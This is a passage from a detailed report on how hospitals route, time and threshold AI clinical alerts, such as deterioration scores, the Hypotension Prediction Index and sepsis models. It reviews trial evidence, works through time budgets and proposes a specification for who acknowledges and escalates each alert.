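4. The physician can start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
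5. The remote nurse follows the case to check that the staff complete the steps.

Three people can handle the alert in turn because it comes early enough that nobody has to act immediately. The rapid response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients. The workload is also light, at about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. However, the threshold that keeps alerts this infrequent has a sensitivity of 49%, so the software misses about half of the patients who deteriorate.

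Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals in stages from August 2016. Escobar compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient set off an alert with 28,462 in which the patient would have set one off had the system been running. In the 30 days after the alert, 15.8% of patients died with the system and 20.4% without it. The adjusted relative risk was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90), or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 ward patients by Escobar's estimate. Mortality didn't rise among patients who never reached the alert threshold, as it might have if the extra attention to flagged patients had harmed others.

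The study's main weakness is that Kaiser set the rollout order for most hospitals for practical reasons, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement. Escobar adjusted for trends over time but found no clinically significant differences in vital-sign measurements, treatments or care directives that might explain the lower mortality. The study can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

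An auditor should look closely at the alerts that the remote nurse rejects. If the nurse reads the chart and decides not to call, the bedside team never learns about the alert. The log should record this as an override under the nurse's name, or nobody can tell it from an unanswered alert. Cost may also rule out the arrangement for smaller hospitals, since Kaiser shares its remote nurses among 21 hospitals.

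### A remote team advises the operating room

The TECTONICS trial tested remote support for anesthesia at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis from July 2019 to January 2023. A team led by an anesthesiologist worked in a monitoring suite called the Anesthesiology Control Tower. They had live data from the operating rooms, automatic alerts and machine-learning forecasts of complications. If they thought an alert mattered, they messaged or phoned the anesthesia clinician in the room, who decided what to do. Each day, the researchers randomly assigned operating rooms to receive this support or usual care.

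The trial included 71,927 operations and found no significant difference in any of its four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium, among the 7,917 patients assessed | 32.7% | 32.1% |

This study has the strongest design among the main studies of the four arrangements, but the remote team contacted the operating room about an alert in only 6.3% of the cases assigned to support. That group had 641 deaths. If the contacted patients had an average risk of death, about 40 of those deaths were among them. Preventing even ten more deaths would have been impossible to distinguish from chance.

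Two other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. The same clinicians treated patients in both groups, so advice about one patient could improve the care of the next. The hospital was also well staffed, with each anesthesiologist usually supervising two or three nurse anesthetists or one or two residents. Remote support might help more where supervision is thinner, but nobody has yet shown this in a trial of similar size.

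The alert software may be more useful to the clinician in the room than to a remote team. An earlier nonrandomized study by Kheterpal and colleagues found that patients spent less time with low blood pressure when anesthesia clinicians used the same alert software themselves. When an alert gives only minutes of warning, as the Hypotension Prediction Index does, sending it through a remote reader also uses up some of that time. The anesthesia clinician in the room should therefore receive the alert first, with any remote team as backup.

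### The alert summons a rapid response team

Ward staff don't always call for help when they should. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* notes that a hospital's emergency team had trouble finding unstable patients, even those who met the criteria, unless the ward called. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes such failures to dependence on individual bedside staff and recommends the redundancy common in high-reliability industries, where the system keeps working if one part fails.

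RWJBarnabas Health built in that redundancy by sending its alerts directly to the rapid response team instead of the attending physician or bedside nurse. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that the hospital's electronic record recalculates every 15 minutes. Becker's Hospital Review describes three levels, with red for scores of 60 or higher. The hospital group adjusted the system for oversensitivity before choosing who would receive the alerts.

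Nahass and colleagues (2026) studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, mortality fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for risk. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care didn't rise significantly.

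A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alert from everything else that changed. The hospitals also trained staff and added alerts to the electronic record, and the researchers credit the combination. Smaller before-and-after studies found results in the same direction. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports 173 deaths among 2,139 patients before automatic notices were introduced and 147 among 2,263 afterward.

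The randomized evidence is less encouraging. Escobar describes a trial in which Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid response team and found shorter hospital stays but no change in mortality or intensive care admissions. The trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study, so it could have missed a modest effect.

The number of rapid response calls is a poor measure of success. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* followed 9,938 patients at a hospital that used the same Epic score to prompt a joint review by the patient's own nurse and physician. The intervention reduced the combined risk of a rapid response call, intensive care transfer or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The study compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, who should otherwise be similar, so it supports a causal claim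 better than a before-and-after study does. But it counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted its alert to increase these calls.

An automatic summons can still be a strict human-in-the-loop design, because sending a team to the bedside doesn't change treatment. The team examines the patient and then decides. Xi (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* that the system "automatically activated" the team. Yet more than 60% of high-risk stays had no rapid response call after the system went live, which suggests that staff still judged which notifications needed a full response.

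The design is no longer strict if the alert also triggers standing orders, such as a fluid infusion that a nurse must start before anyone has evaluated the patient. The software then in effect determines the treatment, even though a person carries it out.

The definition also omits how sending staff to an alert affects other patients. A team responding to a false alert is unavailable to anyone else, and no clinician reviews that choice for the patient the team was called away from. The hospital should therefore limit how many calls the software can generate per shift, let the team leader decline a call, and check outcomes among patients who had no alert, as Escobar did.

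### Alerts for the surgeon

General predictions of risk should reach surgeons before an operation, because their hands and eyes are occupied during it. Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Development of an Explainable AI Framework for Real-Time Surgical Risk Surveillance*, asked 20 surgeons and anesthesiologists about MySurgeryRisk, a tool that predicts nine complications after surgery. For planned operations, the doctors assessed risk weeks ahead and usually made the decision at a clinic visit two to four weeks before surgery. In emergencies, they decided during the diagnostic tests or even while staff prepared the patient for the operating room.

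The participants liked that the tool needed no manual data entry, but some distrusted the records it would use. One said, "Epic is filled with inconsistencies." The participants saw a prototype with invented patient data, so the study can help with timing and design but can't show whether the tool improves care.

During the operation, alerts about blood pressure or breathing should go to the anesthesia clinician. That clinician can tell the surgeon aloud if the cause may be in the surgical field, such as bleeding or pressure on a large vessel.

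Live video guidance is different because the surgeon has to judge it personally. AAMC's *AI joins the OR staff with an assignment* lists image analysis and risk warnings among the tools surgeons are testing, but evidence that these tools benefit patients is limited, as the gallbladder research described earlier illustrates.

Prospective research on surgical AI has concentrated on tools other than video guidance. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models meant to prevent infections, stroke, and heart and lung complications. Eleven tested the Hypotension Prediction Index, mostly with funding from its manufacturer. Only a few of the models were in routine use, and no study fully met the reporting standard the reviewers applied. The review did not cover video guidance, so it can't show whether overlays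 work.

Other people in the room can help, but their roles also need testing. An assistant surgeon watches the same screen and can call for a pause if the surgeon seems to have missed a warning. A circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, can note the surgeon's spoken response but usually isn't trained to judge where a duct runs. The anesthesia clinician monitors the patient's condition and shouldn't have to watch the surgical video as well.

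When a warning gives the surgeon only seconds, there is no time for a deputy to take over, so the rule for an unanswered alert has to be simple. The software leaves the instruments alone, keeps the warning visible without blocking the surgeon's view, and saves the video for later review. It must never indicate that cutting is safe because no one answered.

### What happens when nobody owns the alert

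Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML since 2023 to predict which surgical patients will die within 30 days or spend more than 24 hours in intensive care. Its score appears in the electronic record before surgery. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used it at the hospital's pre-admission center.

The staff thought the score could help in ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. They lacked clear instructions on what to do with a result, and they saw using the score more as procedure than as patient care. Unclear roles and professional hierarchy also made them feel less responsible for the score. For example, a nurse might see a high score and assume the anesthesiologist will act on it, while the anesthesiologist assumes the nurse would have called if it mattered.

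The study covers opinions at one center, and CARES-ML is a planning score, not a live alert. But the same confusion would do more harm in an intensive care unit, where staff have less time to discover that nobody has acted.

### A worked specification

The example below is for a sepsis alert in a 20-bed surgical intensive care unit. The time limits are proposed starting points, and no trial has established them.

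| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The prescriber assigned to that bed on the current shift, by name and on a hospital phone |
| Copy | The bedside nurse, who can add observations and call for an immediate review |
| Deputy | A second prescriber on duty, named on the same roster |
| Time to acknowledge | 10 minutes, after which the alert goes to the deputy |
| Final escalation | At 20 minutes, a phone call to the senior intensive care physician on duty and the charge nurse |
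| Time to evaluate | 30 minutes from acknowledgment, including a look at the patient |
| Permitted responses | Confirm, dismiss, or pause for up to two hours to wait for a named test or observation |
| Permitted software actions | Send, repeat and escalate the alert, and display an unsigned order form |
| Forbidden software actions | Sign or start an order, or change a pump or ventilator setting |
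| If nobody answers | Current treatment continues, the alert stays open, and the calls repeat every five minutes |

Acknowledging the alert and evaluating the patient have separate time limits because a clinician can tap a phone without going to the bedside. An acknowledgment pauses escalation for 30 minutes. If the clinician hasn't recorded a decision by then, the alert goes to the deputy. These limits are demanding, given how long many TREWS alerts went without an evaluation, so the unit should measure its own performance in a silent trial and a drill before setting them.

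Repeat alerts can be as much of a problem as missing ones. Duke University's deterioration system checks patients every 20 minutes and, after sending a page, silences further notices about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. This reduces pages, but if nobody reads the first one, staff might not get another about that patient for six hours. In this specification, only a recorded decision can silence an alert, and the alert resumes early if the patient gets markedly worse.

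The last person in the chain has to be on duty at all hours. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* lists round-the-clock emergency outreach teams among the factors that made sepsis alerts more effective at four English hospital organizations. It also reports that alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care, which is another reason to test this arrangement locally.

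If nobody answers an alert, leaving treatment unchanged could delay antibiotics for a patient who needs them. Starting the drugs automatically would avoid that delay, but it would break the strict design and treat many patients who don't have sepsis. The hospital should instead focus on making sure that somebody answers.

Suppose the alert appears at 3:10 a.m. while the assigned physician is placing a line in another patient. At 3:20 it goes to the deputy, who acknowledges it at 3:22 and reaches the bedside at 3:35. The deputy finds that the patient's fast heart rate began when a pain medication wore off, treats the pain, and pauses the alert while a lactate test is pending. The log shows that the first physician didn't answer the alert and that the deputy paused it because of the pending test. If the result isn't back by 5:35, the alert returns to whoever is then assigned to that bed.

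## Working out how much time the clinician has

The sepsis specification above gives a prescriber half an hour to evaluate an alert. An anesthesiologist can't take that long over a blood pressure alert, because the pressure may fall within three minutes. Before a hospital sets a time limit or names a recipient, it should check that a clinician has time to review the alert before the predicted event.

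### The time budget

An alert can prevent the event it predicts only if this inequality holds:

> warning time > noticing + reviewing + preparing treatment + treatment taking effect

The response time covers noticing, reviewing and preparing, and ends when the patient gets the first treatment. So the hospital needs to know the warning time, the response time and how long the treatment takes to work.

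Warning time and response time both start when the alert appears in front of the recipient. Timing for the drug starts when the clinician gives it. Warning time ends when the predicted event begins. For HPI, that is when the pressure drops below 65 mmHg, even though researchers count a drop as an event only once it has lasted a minute.

Alert latency passes before any of these clocks start. Suppose the pressure wave first changes at 10:00:00, the alert appears at 10:00:40, and the pressure drops below 65 at 10:03:20. The latency is 40 seconds and the warning time is 160 seconds. Warning time is measured from the alert, so it already excludes the latency, and subtracting the 40 seconds from the 160 would count them twice.

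As an exception, some manufacturers may measure warning time from the moment the software computes the score. If the message then takes 15 seconds to reach a phone, the hospital has to subtract those 15 seconds once.

An alert that fails the test can still be useful, because treatment that starts to work 30 seconds after the pressure drops will shorten the episode. But the hospital shouldn't claim that its clinicians have time to review the alert and still prevent the episode.

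### Delays before the alert

IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment, defines two delays:

- **Alarm condition delay** is the time from the triggering event in the patient until the alarm system determines that an alarm condition exists. Averaging a signal or waiting for a second reading adds to it.
- **Alarm signal generation delay** is the time from that determination until the equipment produces the sound or visual signal.

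These definitions suit a simple alarm better than a predictive one, because it is easier to tell when a pressure crossed a limit than when a waveform began to look risky. A manufacturer can still report how long the software waits after the first high score and how long the signal takes to appear.

Software that reads the electronic record also has to wait for the data to be entered. A nurse may measure a heart rate and enter it later, and laboratory results arrive some time after the blood draw. The software then has to run again, which it does every 15 minutes at RWJBarnabas, every 20 minutes at Duke and every hour at Kaiser.

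In a hypothetical case, a nurse draws blood for a lactate test at 8:00, the laboratory posts the result at 8:50, the model runs at 9:00, and the alert reaches a phone at 9:01. The latency is 61 minutes, and a better algorithm could not shorten the 50-minute wait for the laboratory result.

These delays can also distort a validation study. If researchers timestamp the lactate result at 8:00, when the blood was drawn, instead of 8:50, when it became available, they overstate the model's warning time by 50 minutes. An auditor should ask whether the study used the time of collection or the time the result became available.

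### How HPI raises an alert

The developers of HPI used machine learning to choose 23 features of the arterial pressure wave from more than 2.6 million candidates, according to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* (Sidiropoulou, Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2022). The score comes from a logistic regression, a formula that weights each feature and turns the total into a likelihood. The wave can come from a catheter in an artery or, in newer versions, a finger cuff.

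The audible alarm at 85 is the first of two stages. *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension* (Bao, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, a window that pops up on the screen if the score is above 85 on two successive 20-second updates. Waiting for the second reading filters out brief spikes but adds to the alarm condition delay.

The main part of the review is reading the monitor's second screen, which helps the clinician choose among fluid, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, and a vasopressor (a drug that tightens the blood vessels). An anesthesiologist who skips this screen will respond faster but may treat the wrong problem.

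### How much warning HPI gives

Rellum and colleagues compared HPI with a much simpler alarm that sounds when MAP falls below a fixed threshold somewhat above 65. They used recordings from 91 surgical patients in Amsterdam, which included 448 episodes of low blood pressure. They calculated the scores afterward, so no clinician had acted on them.

| Alert | Mean warning time | PPV | Events missed |
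|---|---|---|---|
| HPI popup (85 or above for 40 seconds) | 2.59 minutes | 55.6% | 1.1% |
| HPI, first reading of 85 or above | 2.39 minutes | 30.6% | 1.1% |
| MAP below 70 mmHg | 1.75 minutes | 32.1% | 1.4% |
| MAP below 72 mmHg | 2.23 minutes | 27.3% | 0.8% |
| MAP below 75 mmHg | 3.52 minutes | 20.5% | 3.0% |

Fewer than a third of the first-reading alerts and a little over half of the popups were correct, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of low blood pressure.

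The popup's advantage over a plain threshold is fewer false alerts. A MAP threshold of 75 gave almost a minute more warning than the popup, but about four in five of its alerts were false.

Much of that advantage seems to come from the 40-second wait. When Rellum and colleagues applied the same wait to a MAP threshold of 72, the PPV rose to 50.2%, the alarm missed 0.5% of events, and the difference in warning time disappeared. Monitors did not offer a delayed MAP alarm at the time, and the researchers want a prospective trial before anyone treats it as equivalent to HPI. A buyer can still ask a vendor what HPI adds to a MAP alarm with the same delay.

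Another attempt to gain time was to extend the recent trend in blood pressure as a straight line. Projecting five minutes ahead this way missed 96% of events, because blood pressure often rises briefly before it drops.

The true PPV may be higher than the reported figures. The researchers counted an alert as false unless it stayed on until the pressure fell. They had no record of treatments, so they inferred them from sudden rises in pressure. If a clinician prevented an episode and the researchers missed the treatment, they would have counted a correct alert as false.

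### Why early studies suggested 15 minutes

The original validation study, by Hatib and colleagues in 2018, reported a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 87% at 15 minutes before an event, and 92% for both at five minutes. These figures measure accuracy at fixed times before an event rather than the time between alert and event, so they don't contradict a mean warning of about two and a half minutes.

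The developers trained HPI on stretches of the pressure wave recorded at set times before known episodes. Rellum and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean HPI predicts an episode 5, 10 or 15 minutes before it happens. A researcher can pick an episode, look back 15 minutes and find a high score, but a clinician who sees the score rise has to wait to find out whether and when the pressure will fall.

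The choice of recordings also favored the software. Hatib and colleagues defined an event as a MAP below 65 and a non-event as a MAP above 75, and left out everything in between. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in 2022 that this selection bias made HPI look better than it was. The excluded periods include those when a patient's pressure hovers around 70 for an hour without falling further, which is when false alarms tend to occur. Leaving them out makes a pressure of 70 look like a much surer sign of a coming event than it is in the operating room.

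Sidiropoulou and colleagues defend HPI by citing a study of 255 patients by Davies and colleagues, which kept the middle range and still found a sensitivity and specificity of 86% five minutes ahead. But the PPVs in their review range from 12.6% in a study of 23 patients having heart or major vascular surgery to 83% in one of 320 surgical patients. The populations, sensors and counting methods all differed, so a hospital can't assume its own results will match any of these figures.

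Researchers also disagree about whether HPI mostly repeats what MAP already shows. *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) cites analyses in which the two are very closely correlated and an HPI of 85 typically corresponds to a MAP of about 72. Rellum and colleagues found a range of pressures at the same score, so the software could be picking up something else in the pressure wave. They add that correlation ignores timing. If HPI rose a minute before the pressure fell, the two would correlate strongly, but the clinician would still have a minute's warning.

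### A worked budget

A trial in Rome measured how quickly anesthesiologists responded to alerts (Frassanito, Giuri and colleagues, 2023, *Hypotension Prediction Index guided Goal Directed therapy and the amount of Hypotension*). In the 30 women whose anesthesiologists used HPI during major cancer surgery, the median time from alert to first treatment was 60 seconds, with quartiles of 20 and 140 seconds.

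The table combines these times with the mean warning time for an HPI popup. It assumes a vasopressor takes 60 seconds to work after injection.

| Seconds | Fast response (lower quartile) | Median response | Slow response (upper quartile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time (measured, Rellum and colleagues) | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| Response time (measured, Frassanito and colleagues) | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| Vasopressor takes effect (assumed) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
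| Time left (calculated) | 75 | 35 | −45 |

An average warning leaves 95 seconds for a response. The median response would have been in time with 35 seconds to spare, but at least a quarter of the responses in Rome would have been too late.

Preparing the drug can use up most of those 95 seconds. If we assume that the anesthesiologist takes 10 seconds to notice the alert and 25 seconds to give a drug that is ready in a syringe, 60 seconds are left to review the alert. If someone first has to draw up the drug, and we assume this takes another 60 seconds, no time is left for review. Having the vasopressor ready before the operation could therefore leave more time for review than any change to the screen would.

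Fluid is much slower. Assuming a 250 ml infusion takes five minutes to run in and work, fluid given after the median response time takes effect six minutes after the alert, more than twice the average warning time. The alert may still be a good reason to give fluid, but fluid alone is unlikely to prevent that episode.

These results are rough for several reasons:

- The warning times and response times come from different hospitals and patients.
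- An average hides the short warnings, which are the ones that cause trouble.
- Frassanito and colleagues measured from the alert at a score of 85. The 143-second average for first-reading alerts may be a better match, and it would take 12 seconds off every result.
- The physicians in Rome had training in HPI, and a researcher was in the room to record events. Ordinary teams may be slower.

A hospital can do better with its own data. It should log the warning time and response time for each alert and report the share of alerts for which the inequality holds. The total should include unanswered alerts, because leaving them out would make responses look faster than they were.

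### What the HPI trials found

The first prominent trial, HYPE (2020), made the approach look very promising. OR Manager's *Effect of AI early warning system for intraoperative hypotension* (2020) describes it as a preliminary study of 68 patients at one center in the Netherlands. The median patient had low blood pressure for 8.0 minutes with HPI and a treatment protocol, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care, according to *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*. Episodes of high blood pressure did not increase.

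Later that year, Maheshwari and colleagues found no difference in low blood pressure between the two groups in a trial of 214 patients. Both groups had a time-weighted average of 0.14 mmHg, which combines the depth and duration of low pressure and averages them over the whole operation. More than half of the alerts led to no treatment. Sidiropoulou and colleagues report that the investigators attributed the result to this noncompliance, the short warning time and a complicated treatment protocol. All three are problems with the time budget, since a complicated protocol takes longer to follow.

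When clinicians in that trial responded to an alert, hypotension was 57% lower. This doesn't show that HPI works when clinicians follow it, because the trial didn't randomize which alerts were treated, and clinicians may have acted on the ones that were easiest to treat. The control group also had little room for improvement, because the investigators had told clinicians in both groups to avoid hypotension.

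When clinicians treat nearly every alert, patients can spend less time with low blood pressure but more time with high blood pressure. In a trial in Athens, Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, told anesthesiologists to act immediately when the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) rose above 85, and treatment followed 91% of the alerts. Among the 99 patients, the median time with low blood pressure was 8.7 minutes with HPI and 24.2 without it. The median time with high blood pressure, a MAP above 100, was 24.3 minutes with HPI and 11.3 without it.

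The researchers think overtreatment was the probable cause, and add that studies have not linked high pressure during surgery to the same harms as low pressure. Still, if almost half of all popups are false, a team that treats every one will give drugs to many patients who don't need them. Telling clinicians to act immediately saves time mainly by cutting the review that a human-in-the-loop requirement is supposed to protect.

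Frassanito and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Patients in the HPI group had low blood pressure for a median of 7 minutes, compared with 35 in the control group, but they also received more noradrenaline, a vasopressor. Half of the HPI group had at least one episode of MAP above 110, compared with 14% of the control group.

In the study by Bao and colleagues, clinicians could ignore alerts. At 11 American hospitals, 406 patients monitored with HPI had low blood pressure for an average of 9 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for earlier patients at the same hospitals, a reduction of about 65%. The reduction was 35% when the researchers compared trial patients with others who had surgery during the same period. Much of the apparent benefit depended on which patients were used for comparison, and neither comparison was randomized.

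None of these studies was large enough to show whether patients recovered better. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, a study of 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Every hospital had experience with HPI. The protocol called for treatment once the score exceeded 80, which should give slightly more warning than a threshold of 85.

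| Outcome | HPI | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Received drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

None of the differences in patient outcomes was statistically significant. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or a real harm. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, but it was less common than they expected.

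The trial doesn't show why HPI made no clear difference, because the researchers did not assess blood pressure during surgery and nobody was in the operating room to check whether clinicians followed the protocol. The clinicians may have responded too late, or they may have prevented low blood pressure without benefiting the kidneys. Low blood pressure is associated with kidney injury, but nobody has established that preventing it with HPI reduces the injury.

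A 2026 meta-analysis by Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues combines this 917-patient trial with seven smaller ones, for 1,534 patients in total. HPI reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 8 to 33), but did not significantly change kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay. Most of the patients in the outcome results came from the 917-patient trial, so the meta-analysis provides little independent confirmation of that trial's outcome findings.

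The reviewers rated the blood pressure results at high risk of bias. Clinicians knew which patients had HPI and could have watched their pressure more closely for that reason. Several of the reviewers have received fees from the manufacturer, which makes their unfavorable conclusion about outcomes somewhat more persuasive.

Faster responses can reduce the minutes a patient spends with low blood pressure, but no trial has shown that they prevent kidney injury or death. This matters when a hospital decides how hard to push its anesthesiologists to respond quickly, because fewer minutes of low pressure is a weak reason to let them skip the review.

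### Sepsis alerts that come after recognition

Clinicians usually have hours to respond to sepsis, so a 30-minute review leaves them enough time to act. But the alert must also appear before the team suspects sepsis, or it may come too late to be useful.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this with the Epic Sepsis Model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The figure was 62% when they counted all predictions up to the time a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 47% when they left out predictions made after clinicians had begun to test for or treat it.

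A likely reason is that the model picks up traces of the clinicians' own suspicion, such as orders for lactate tests, blood cultures and antibiotics.

Among later products, the Sepsis ImmunoScore requires a blood culture order, so it may help confirm or rule out a suspicion of sepsis, but a hospital shouldn't count it as an early warning. The Bayesian Health flag has no such requirement, so a hospital should ask how many of its flags come before the first culture or antibiotic order.

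An alert can be much less useful if the team already suspects the problem. In the invented table at the start, 40 of 135 sepsis alerts were correct. Suppose 25 of those 40 appeared after someone had ordered a blood culture. The PPV is still 30%, but only 15 of the 135 alerts, or 11%, identified sepsis before the team suspected it.

An auditor can check this by comparing the times of the alert, the first blood culture order and the first antibiotic order. A physician may be worried well before ordering anything, so the share of alerts that come before the physician recognizes the problem is probably smaller than these times suggest.

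### How early is too early?

Raising an alert earlier gives the clinician more time but fewer signs to see at the bedside. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, asked physicians to judge this tradeoff for ICUGuardian, a system built on large language models. Each hour, the system reviews an intensive care patient's record and decides whether to raise an alert. It keeps a memory of the patient's course so it can withhold repeated alerts about the same problem.

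The researchers tested ICUGuardian by replaying 100 past intensive care stays. They gave it only the records available at each simulated hour, so it could not use a laboratory result before it existed. ICUGuardian anticipated 78.7% of 61 new treatments, which included vasopressors, mechanical ventilation, dialysis and blood products.

For each of 46 alerts, three intensive care physicians reviewed the alert time and the time treatment began, without knowing which came from the software. The alerts came a median of 4.84 hours before treatment, and the physicians rated the timing as acceptable in 82.6% of 138 assessments.

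| Alert before treatment | Mean rating of the alert's timing (3 = acceptable) |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 hours | 3.90 |
| 6 to 9 hours | 3.82 |
| 9 to 12 hours | 3.53 |
| More than 12 hours | 2.73 |

This suggests an upper limit of about 12 hours for such alerts, but only five of the reviewed alerts came earlier than that, so the limit is very uncertain.

The median of 4.84 hours also has two limitations. The researchers reviewed only pairs in which the alert and the treatment were more than an hour apart, which excluded the shortest lead times. The median also measures the time from alert to treatment, and treatment can start after the problem does. In one of their examples, ICUGuardian raised a blood pressure alert when the patient's MAP was already low, at 64. The next treatment might have begun much later, but the physician had no advance warning of the low blood pressure.

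The timing review included only alerts paired with a treatment that the patient eventually received. Across the whole replay, 195 of the 271 treatment alerts did not match an eligible treatment. Many of those patients had relevant abnormal results, so some of the alerts may have been reasonable, but a clinician would still have had to review them. The replay can't show how long those reviews would take or whether earlier treatment would help. Software that checks the record once an hour could not replace an alert that has to appear within seconds.

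### What human delay costs

Trials of closed-loop control give some idea of how much low blood pressure results from relying on a person to adjust treatment. Two such trials tested software that adjusts a vasopressor infusion.

In *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021), Joosten, Chirnoaga and colleagues randomly assigned 30 patients having abdominal surgery to automatic or manual control of noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine). Patients under automatic control spent a median of 1.6% of the operation with a MAP more than 10% below their own baseline, compared with 15.4% under manual control. For a MAP below 65, the figures were 0.2% and 4.5%, a difference of about ten minutes in a four-hour operation.

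In a second trial that year, *Computer-assisted Individualized Hemodynamic Management*, Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues combined the automatic infusion with software that advised clinicians on giving fluids. Among 38 patients, the median time below the same personal threshold was 1.2% of the operation with computer assistance and 21.5% without it.

The software in both trials reacted to the measured pressure without predicting anything. Frequent small adjustments may therefore keep blood pressure steadier than a few minutes of warning followed by a manual response. This is an argument against strict human-in-the-loop design for this task, and a hospital that insists on approval before every dose change should accept that patients may spend some extra minutes with low blood pressure.

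It is much less clear whether those minutes matter to patients. Both trials were small, came from a group that had helped develop the controller, and measured blood pressure as the main outcome. The second trial found no significant difference in minor complications. After the 917-patient HPI trial, better blood pressure readings are not enough to show better recovery.

Delay is only part of the gap between automatic and manual control. An anesthesiologist has other work to do, may deliberately tolerate a slightly low pressure, and can't adjust a pump as often as software can. Neither trial had a group in which the software proposed each change and the anesthesiologist approved it. Such a group would show how much time approval adds, which is what a hospital choosing between a strict design and closed-loop control most needs to know.

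## Setting the alert threshold and handling overrides

Clinicians override many alerts because they come too late to be useful. An alert that comes after the team has recognized the problem adds no information, and one that comes seconds before the event leaves no time to act. A hospital can get alerts earlier by lowering the score that triggers them, but more of them will be false. It can also require clinicians to confirm each response, but every added step slows them down.

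These problems leave different traces in the log:

| Problem | What the clinician is likely to do | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The alert comes too late | Dismiss it, because treatment is under way | An override of a correct alert |
| The warning is too short | Treat the patient and ignore the screen | An unanswered alert |
| The alert comes very early | Find nothing at the bedside and dismiss it | An override that may later look like a mistake |
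| The response takes too many steps | Click through to clear the screen | An acceptance without a review |

In the blood pressure budget above, the median response left 35 seconds to spare. A dialog box that took 15 seconds to complete would use almost half of that. For a sepsis alert, 15 seconds matters much less than whether the alert comes before the team suspects an infection.

Many sepsis models predict when a patient will meet Sepsis-3, a standard definition that combines suspected infection with signs of organ dysfunction, but this may be the wrong target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read case descriptions based on eight real patients with sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition (95%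 confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). An alert that correctly predicted Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would have reached them about three hours after they wanted to treat. People answering a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than staff on a busy shift, so the real gap could be smaller.

### A worked threshold

Suppose an intensive care unit tests an alert over 1,000 patient-days, during which 50 events occur. The software issues at most one alert per patient-day, and each alert takes three minutes to review. It has two settings. At the more sensitive setting, a larger share of alerts are false, so staff act on a smaller share of them. All the numbers are assumed.

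| | 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90% sensitivity, 80% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 45 |
| False alerts | 95 | 190 |
| All alerts | 135 | 235 |
| PPV | 30% | 19% |
| Review time | 6 hours 45 minutes | 11 hours 45 minutes |
| Share of alerts that clinicians act on | 80% | 60% |
| True events that clinicians act on | 32 | 27 |
| False alerts that clinicians act on | 76 | 114 |

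The more sensitive setting detects five more events, but clinicians act on five fewer. They also treat or investigate 38 more patients who have nothing wrong. Review takes five more hours, or one hour for each additional event detected.

Clinicians would have to act on 32 of the 45 true alerts (71%) at the second setting to match the first. That could happen even if they still acted on 60% of alerts overall. The table assumes that they act on true and false alerts equally often. If they could tell the two apart a little, and acted on 80% of the true alerts and 55% of the false ones, they would catch 36 events at the second, more sensitive setting, which is more than at the first. So the best threshold depends on how well clinicians can judge an alert at the bedside, which a vendor's accuracy figures don't measure.

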